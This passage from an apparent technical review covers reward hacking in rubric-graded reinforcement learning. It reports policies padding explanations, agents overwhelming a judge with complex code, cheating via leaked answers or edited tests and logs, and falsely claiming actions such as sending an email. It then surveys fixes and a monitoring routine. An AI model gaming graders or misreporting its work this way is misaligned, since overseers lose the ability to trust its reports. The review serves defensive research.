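Features associated with good answers became common sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the genuine part of the reward spreads such features by itself, and the bonus then drives their further spread. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature was at the start, which could matter just as much, since a policy can't earn a bonus for something it never writes.

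Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. The feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps in every run except the one with the three-part format. The model could produce that format on request only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. The size of the bonus made little difference to how fast the format spread. Its share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

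Self-praise was the slowest to appear and did the most harm on each task's main benchmark. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. The model scored 44.4 when trained with the word bonus, 43.2 with the closing-phrase bonus, and 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. A 300-step trial run would not have revealed the problem with self-praise.

The planted bonuses are cruder than most real faults, but something very like the bonus for particular words has occurred in a real product. OpenAI traced its models' unusually frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favor metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to other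 personalities during training. Those figures imply about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI says in *Where the goblins came from* that it removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Unlike this habit, a slight tendency to overstate what an agent had done would be harmful and hard to notice.

### Lenient errors and harsh errors

CHERRL's clean score and the Scale AI panel both come from language models, which have faults of their own. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task that a program can grade exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an agent's tool call based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. The policy has to explain the decision by naming the features behind it. The features' values can be combined in only 124,416 ways, so a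 program can work out which features mattered.

The exact reward is an F1 score for the features named, with small deductions for excess length or the wrong decision. Suppose three features determine a decision and the policy names eight, including those three. Its recall is 1 but its precision is only 3/8, so its F1 is 0.55. A lenient grader that checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision would give it a full score.

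Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against different faulty graders and used the exact program to track the true score, which was 0.731 before training. Where a table cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Training grader | True score after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838, 0.905 | The policy named fewer irrelevant features |
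| Asks only whether the named features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 | It padded its explanations with extra features |
| Asks only whether any relevant feature is missing | 0.692 | It padded them here too |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 | 137 of 150 steps gave no training signal |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | Little harm |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | It learned from a diluted signal and got worse |
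| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | The same, slightly more so |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 | No clear harm |

The grader that checked only whether the named features were enough gave a final score of 0.94 to one of its policies that padded their explanations, when the true score was 0.667. The language-model grader also scored too high at first, giving 0.884 when the true score was 0.731, but training against it did no measurable harm. It mostly ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO depends more on ranking than on the level of the scores. This is encouraging for rubric grading, but it comes from a single run with one grader on a narrow task.

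To compare lenient and harsh graders, Arunkumar and colleagues first measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations. Call this $s$. Let $u$ be the share of training steps in which a group's scores differed at all, and let the damage be the true score lost compared with exact grading. Across 13 runs, they fitted

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

with $\beta=1.81$ for graders that score too high on average and 0.77 for graders that score too low. If $s$ is 0.2 and $u$ is 0.6, the formula predicts a loss of 0.22 for the lenient grader and 0.09 for the harsh one. A lenient grader rewards something the policy can learn to do, such as padding. A harsh one tends to mark down good explanations, which wastes some of the signal without pointing to any shortcut.

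Harsh errors are still harmful. Graders that misread 15% or 30% of the features lowered the final score about as much as the lenient graders did. The difference appears only after adjusting for how often each grader ranks explanations wrongly, and it is uncertain. The ratio between the two values of $\beta$ is 2.3 (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3), and a second set of experiments gave 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5).

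In those repeats, the grader that checked for sufficient features harmed the policy in all ten runs, clearly in seven. The loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, less than half of the 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several possible reasons, including the model's numerical precision and the amount of prior training, but none explained the difference. They did find that a policy's ability before training can affect the loss. One small model lost 0.017 when its score before training was 0.672, but 0.087 after extra preparation had raised that score to 0.764. Testing a grader on a weak policy might therefore make it look safer than it is.

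The model also padded its answers on real access policies that it had never seen. It had the highest F1 there, 0.779, because naming nearly everything happened to score well on those policies. A developer would have had to check precision separately to notice the problem.

### The evidence on agents

All of these experiments trained models that write a single answer. Arunkumar and colleagues' policies explain decisions about an agent's tool calls but make no calls themselves. There is little evidence for agents that use tools, and it consists mostly of separate observations.

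The most direct example of a policy exploiting a faulty grader comes from *Gaia2* (2026), which used the grader from its benchmark for agents in changing environments as a reward in reinforcement learning. In search tasks that needed only one action to write a result, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged the content, which then accepted failed attempts. Adding a check on the style of the agent's writing stopped the exploit.

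Other cases show the same mechanism under different conditions:

- **Scripted checks.** *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes command-line agents that earned full reward through leaked answers or missing checks. Some correct solutions earned nothing because the reference answer was wrong.
- **A simulated robot.** In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a model that reads images judged whether a robot had finished an assembly task. Its predicted reward rose throughout training, and the robot never completed the task.
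- **Rewritten prompts.** An automatic optimizer improved an agent's score by making it open every explanation with the grader's favorite terms. The agent became no more precise at finding defects, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports. The optimizer changed only the prompt, so the same weakness can appear without any training of the model.

*OSReward* (2026) compared graders of agents that operate computers and found that the graders' main mistake was accepting unfinished tasks, because they relied more on the agent's text than on the screen. A policy trained against such a grader could earn rewards by writing endings like rollout C's. Criteria about conduct can also be exploited. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent could satisfy a criterion about fixing and retrying by running the same test command several times, which an outcome check would not reward.

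Agents may also be able to tamper with the grader, for example by editing a test or a log. Gupta and Joshi report that such a policy may try to cheat and fail, stop trying, and later cheat successfully, most readily when honest work earns little reward. A developer who saw the first attempts stop could easily conclude too early that the problem was gone.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports a more positive result from training a small agent model with outcome rewards and rubrics for single actions, such as whether a tool call was accurate. During training, action errors fell by about 20% and the overall task score rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. However, the training used only relatively easy tasks with short trajectories, where an outcome reward is more likely to penalize a policy that satisfies the rubric without completing the task.

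*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, calls keeping graders reliable under sustained training an open challenge. A good first step would be to repeat Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison using agents. The new study could also use a better reference than a panel of models, because a booking database and a mail log can show exactly whether most of the airline criteria were met.

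## Finding and repairing faults before and during training

A fault in a rubric is easiest to fix if found before training, when a developer only has to reword a line. Once training starts, the developer has to design the reward to limit the damage, or notice the policy exploiting the fault and step in.

### Attacking the rubric

Suppose an airline agent reads the fare rules, moves the customer's outbound flight to the right day, sends an email, and truthfully reports the move and the email, but accidentally cancels the return flight while making the change. The agent meets all four criteria of the airline rubric and scores 1.0. A new criterion, "Nothing else in the booking changed", would catch the cancellation, and a program could check this criterion by comparing the booking records before and after.

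Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate the search for such attacks with a method called RubricArmor:

1. An attacker model writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. A grader checks that the answer really gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and does serious harm.
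4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect.
5. The grader checks that the answer now loses points, and a reviewer model checks that the valid criteria survived.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair. In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checked only for "Paris", so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

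Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by measuring how often the better answer in each pair scored higher, averaged over nine sets of pairs.

| How a model produced the rubric | Right ranking |
|---|---|
| Wrote it directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Then criticized it without writing an attack | 71.7% |
| Then revised it using an answer with no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| ChasingTail, the best earlier method in the comparison | 74.0% |
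| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model what is wrong with a rubric helped only a little, and most of the gain required a concrete bad answer. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer (an average of 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one benchmark), so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

The benefit in training was less clear. Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics did best on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, often narrowly. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations whose physician-written criteria were not used in training, they beat the best rival by 0.6 to 1.5 points.

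Yang and colleagues warn that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. The acceptance test doesn't require a known good answer to keep its full marks, so a repair that makes the rubric too strict could get through if the reviewer misses it. A developer can add this check using a few trusted attempts. For an agent, the attacker should also act in a test copy of the environment, because a language model could easily describe an attack that the booking system would never allow.

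### Editing attempts to test the reward

Small edits to existing attempts can show what a reward favors, without any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edits an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measures how a weighted-sum reward changes, in points out of 100. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about 1 point, so only the 7.3-point gain is distinguishable from noise. A policy could therefore omit its most important advice, name an extra item and still receive a higher reward.

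To test the grader, Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything the criterion required, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one of their examples, a criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, but the grader gave credit to an answer that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions.

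GPT-5.5 may have failed to remove some of the required content, but that would have to happen very often to explain such high figures. A developer can easily run the same test on an agent by deleting the mail tool's call and reply from rollout A's log, keeping the closing message, and grading the log again. A grader that still gives credit for the email will probably accept rollout C's claim too.

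### Grouping criteria so that they can't compensate

Under a weighted sum, a policy can make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures this effect by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. The model's coverage score, based on criteria specific to each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness score uses physician-written criteria absent from training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Two judges given no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide.

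The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ (or avoids the fault, for a penalty) and 0 otherwise. If the criteria are met independently, getting better at an easy one raises the expected score only in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group is met. When the policy makes the key decision correctly 10% of the time, an easy reminder in the same group can add at most a tenth of the group's weight to the expected score. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

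In the airline rubric, the booking, the email and the true message could form one group with weight 6, with the fare rules separate at weight 2. A then scores 1.0, B 0.75, and C and D 0.25. C's advantage falls from −0.28 to −0.96, so training discourages the false claim much more strongly. But B's advantage rises from +0.28 to +0.58, so training also encourages skipping the fare rules more strongly. Grouping doesn't help if the grader accepts C's claim, because C then still scores 1.0.

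The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
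| Grouped and rewritten, with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights didn't help. A single overall score for the whole checklist did as well as ProRubric, so the evidence in medicine is mainly against adding up separate verdicts rather than for ProRubric's way of grouping them. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2. An overall score has a drawback for agents, however, because it doesn't record which criterion an attempt failed.

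Lv and colleagues found that gates lowered scores, which seems to suggest the opposite. But ProRubric's grader gives one verdict for the whole group, so a single false rejection may be less likely to cancel other credit.

None of the rewards restored appropriateness to its level before training. Credit still adds up across groups, and ProRubric's answers grew from 3,000 to about 9,800 characters. Ordinary imitation of a published set of answers did better on appropriateness, at 66.3, and about as well on HealthBench overall, but it lowered scores on two multiple-choice tests by more than 5 points each.

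### Requiring evidence for credit

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, asks the grader for three scores on each criterion, from 0 to 1, and uses the lowest:

$$\rho_k=\min(u_k^{\text{sat}},\,u_k^{\text{cov}},\,u_k^{\text{sup}})$$

The scores measure whether the answer satisfies the criterion, contains the required information or action, and has supporting evidence. If a trusting grader gives C's email a 1 for satisfaction but finds no email in the log, the credit is 0. An answer with the wrong number contains the required information but fails to satisfy the criterion.

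As a separate check, a small model tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, and its success adds to the reward. MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria and adjusts weights during training. It accepts a new wording only if the wording brings the grader's verdicts closer to reference verdicts on held-out cases and a reviewer agrees that the requirement hasn't changed.

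MetaRubric beat GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard with three models. The better comparison is with Dr. GRPO, which leaves the rubric unchanged and skips the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO came within 0.8 points of MetaRubric on two of the models and slightly beat it on the third. Removing the evidence checks lowered MetaRubric's score by 1.2 points, and freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, so chance could account for differences of this size.

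A new policy trained on the final version of the repaired rubric scored 9.0, below the 10.6 that GRPO reached with a static rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that a policy benefits from corrections that match its current mistakes. If so, a rubric repaired during one run may not suit the next.

In the published setup, GPT-5.4-mini produced both the evidence scores and the reference verdicts used to accept revisions. The verdicts on whether content is present therefore come from the same model that gave credit for missing content in the deletion test. An agent's developer can often avoid relying on that model by having a program check the logs for the required action.

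### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the criteria unchanged but hides a random share of them at each training step. All rollouts on the same task face the same reduced rubric, because GRPO would otherwise compare scores that measure different things. On average this only rescales the differences between rollouts. What it adds is noise, and most of that noise falls on attempts whose lead depends on a single criterion. If the method hides each criterion with probability $f$, the variance it adds to the lead of attempt $i$ is

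$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_{k,i}$ is the attempt's verdict on it minus the group's average. (This is before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.) A trick that satisfies one heavy criterion thus earns an unreliable reward, while an attempt that is better in many ways keeps most of its lead.

The next table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on medical and science questions outside the training set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded these answers, and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward.

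| Training | Medicine, best checkpoint | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best checkpoint | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the run without dropout near its best checkpoint would have given a better policy than training with dropout to the end, so dropout is mostly useful for limiting the damage if training stops too late.

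The smaller gains may also be due to chance. In medicine, two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria hidden scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the run with none hidden scored 23.2. The reported gain of 3.0 points is based on the run that scored 26.2.

If three criteria repeat the same requirement and dropout hides each one independently half the time, it hides all three at once only 12.5% of the time. One variant therefore hides similar criteria as a group. It did better than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, but in an earlier pair of runs on medicine with a 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary dropout did better by 1.1 points.

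Dropout can't add a missing criterion or correct a grader that accepts false claims. It can also hide an essential criterion. If it hides the one on truthful messages, C scores 5/7, or 0.71, in that step. A developer should exempt criteria about honesty and forbidden actions from dropout.

### Writing new criteria from comparisons

Preference comparisons can reveal what a rubric leaves out. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses them this way throughout training. For each question, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the original model or the policy at the previous step. A language model lists differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds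 about eight criteria to the human-written rubric before calculating rewards.

If the airline rubric had no criterion on fare rules, A and B would get the same score. A model that compared them side by side could detect that only one agent checked the rules and write the missing criterion. The grader could then apply that criterion to every later rollout, whereas a preference label would only have ranked that one pair. Developers can in turn use rubric scores to select pairs for DPO.

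The table compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The figures are win rates, except for GPQA-Diamond, which measures accuracy.

| Rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (control: previous step) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

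Pairs beat single answers on every measure. But the 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, shrinks to 2.4 points after adjusting for answer length, so longer answers probably explain much of the gain.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are right and that the grader applies them correctly. The model that writes new criteria gets no label for which answer is better, so it can just as easily write one that rewards a bad habit. Because the rubric keeps changing, scores from different training steps aren't comparable, so a fixed outside test is essential.

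### A monitoring routine

At regular intervals, a developer can run the current policy on a fixed set of tasks that training doesn't use and track five signals.

| Signal | What to measure | How it looks when a fault begins |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out criteria | Score on criteria that never enter the reward | Stalls or falls while the training reward rises |
| Second grader | Verdicts from a model of another family on the same rubric | Rejects a growing share of what the training grader accepts |
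| Comparison without the rubric | Win rate against the untrained policy, with each pair shown in both orders | Falls from one check to the next while the rubric score rises |
| Length | Turns, tool calls and words in the final message | Grows steadily with no gain on the held-out criteria |
| Reading | The 20 best-scoring trajectories, and 20 on which the graders disagree | The same phrase or step turns up in unrelated tasks, or claims have no matching tool call |

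The first signs of a fault can appear early or late in training. In the medical run of *Rubric Dropout* with the full rubric, the stronger grader's score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. The planted habit of self-praise in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments took more than 450 steps to appear. It is sensible to check every 10 or 20 steps at the start, and to keep checking even if the first few hundred steps show no problems.

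The second grader should come from a different model family than the training grader, because a judge related to the training grader measured a smaller loss of appropriateness than an unrelated judge did. The second grader's verdicts give a simple version of the exploitation rate from the previous section. Length is only a warning sign, since halving the length limit didn't restore appropriateness. A short trajectory doesn't prove good conduct, because an agent can also shorten an attempt by skipping the fare rules.

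If a habit appears in a tenth of top-scoring trajectories, reading 20 of them gives an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. Habits that earn undeserved reward are more common in this group, so this works better than reading trajectories at random.

A workable stopping rule has four parts:

1. Save a checkpoint at every check.
2. Pause if the held-out score and the second grader's score both stay below their best for three checks in a row while the training reward is still rising. Pause at once if a program finds a clear rise in false claims or forbidden actions.
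3. Find the cause in the trajectories and repair the rubric or the grader. Resume from the best checkpoint, because the latest one has already learned the habit.
4. Test the final policy on new tasks, since the best of 30 noisy checks will look better than it is.

With 200 pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a single low score is weak evidence of a decline. If the decline in the medical run had been steady, checks every 20 steps would have ended the run around step 300 instead of step 600.

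### When every check is another grader

Most of these signals come from language models, which make mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a grader with a fixed bias can shift its score curve but can't make it fall while the other grader's curve rises. This holds only if the bias stays the same as the answers change. A second grader that penalizes long answers will give lower scores as answers get longer, even if their content is no worse.

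Judges can disagree drastically. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared the trained and untrained models' science answers without a rubric. Of the pairs each judge could decide, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answer in 90% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%. Adding a third model as a judge wouldn't show which of them was right.

Human labels provide a reference point for such scores. On HealthBench's medical criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used as the judge, scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians' labels, while the average physician scored 0.65. For complex answers, the judge scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57. The judge was therefore nearly as reliable as a physician on average, but physicians often disagreed with each other.

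When grading an agent, a direct check of the environment is better evidence than another opinion. A well-written message can persuade a language model that the agent sent an email even when the mail log has no record of it. But such checks cover only what someone thought to record and test, and they fail if the agent can edit the log.

Human audits can find faults that no criterion covers, such as the canceled return flight. Auditors, too, need the logs and the final state, and they should recheck the training grader as the run goes on.

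Any check loses some independence once it influences training. If a held-out criterion reveals a fault and the developer adds that criterion to the reward, the developer has to hold out a new one. Even choosing checkpoints by a second grader's score favors policies that happen to score well with that grader, so the developer should keep at least one human or environment check out of every decision until the end.

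### Remedies tested on agents

The experiments with RubricArmor, ProRubric, MetaRubric, Rubric Dropout and online elicitation used single answers, but there is some evidence on similar remedies for agents. DRACO writes a new rubric for each group of rollouts, much as online elicitation does, but without step credit this worked only about as well as a fixed rubric. A style check stopped the exploit in *Gaia2*. Quinn and colleagues slightly reduced false credit by revising rubrics, but they didn't train an agent on the revised versions.

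Requiring evidence should work well for agents, because tool logs often show directly whether an action took place. Grouping is riskier on long tasks, because large groups, like all-or-nothing scoring, would often give every attempt the same score and leave GRPO no differences to learn from.
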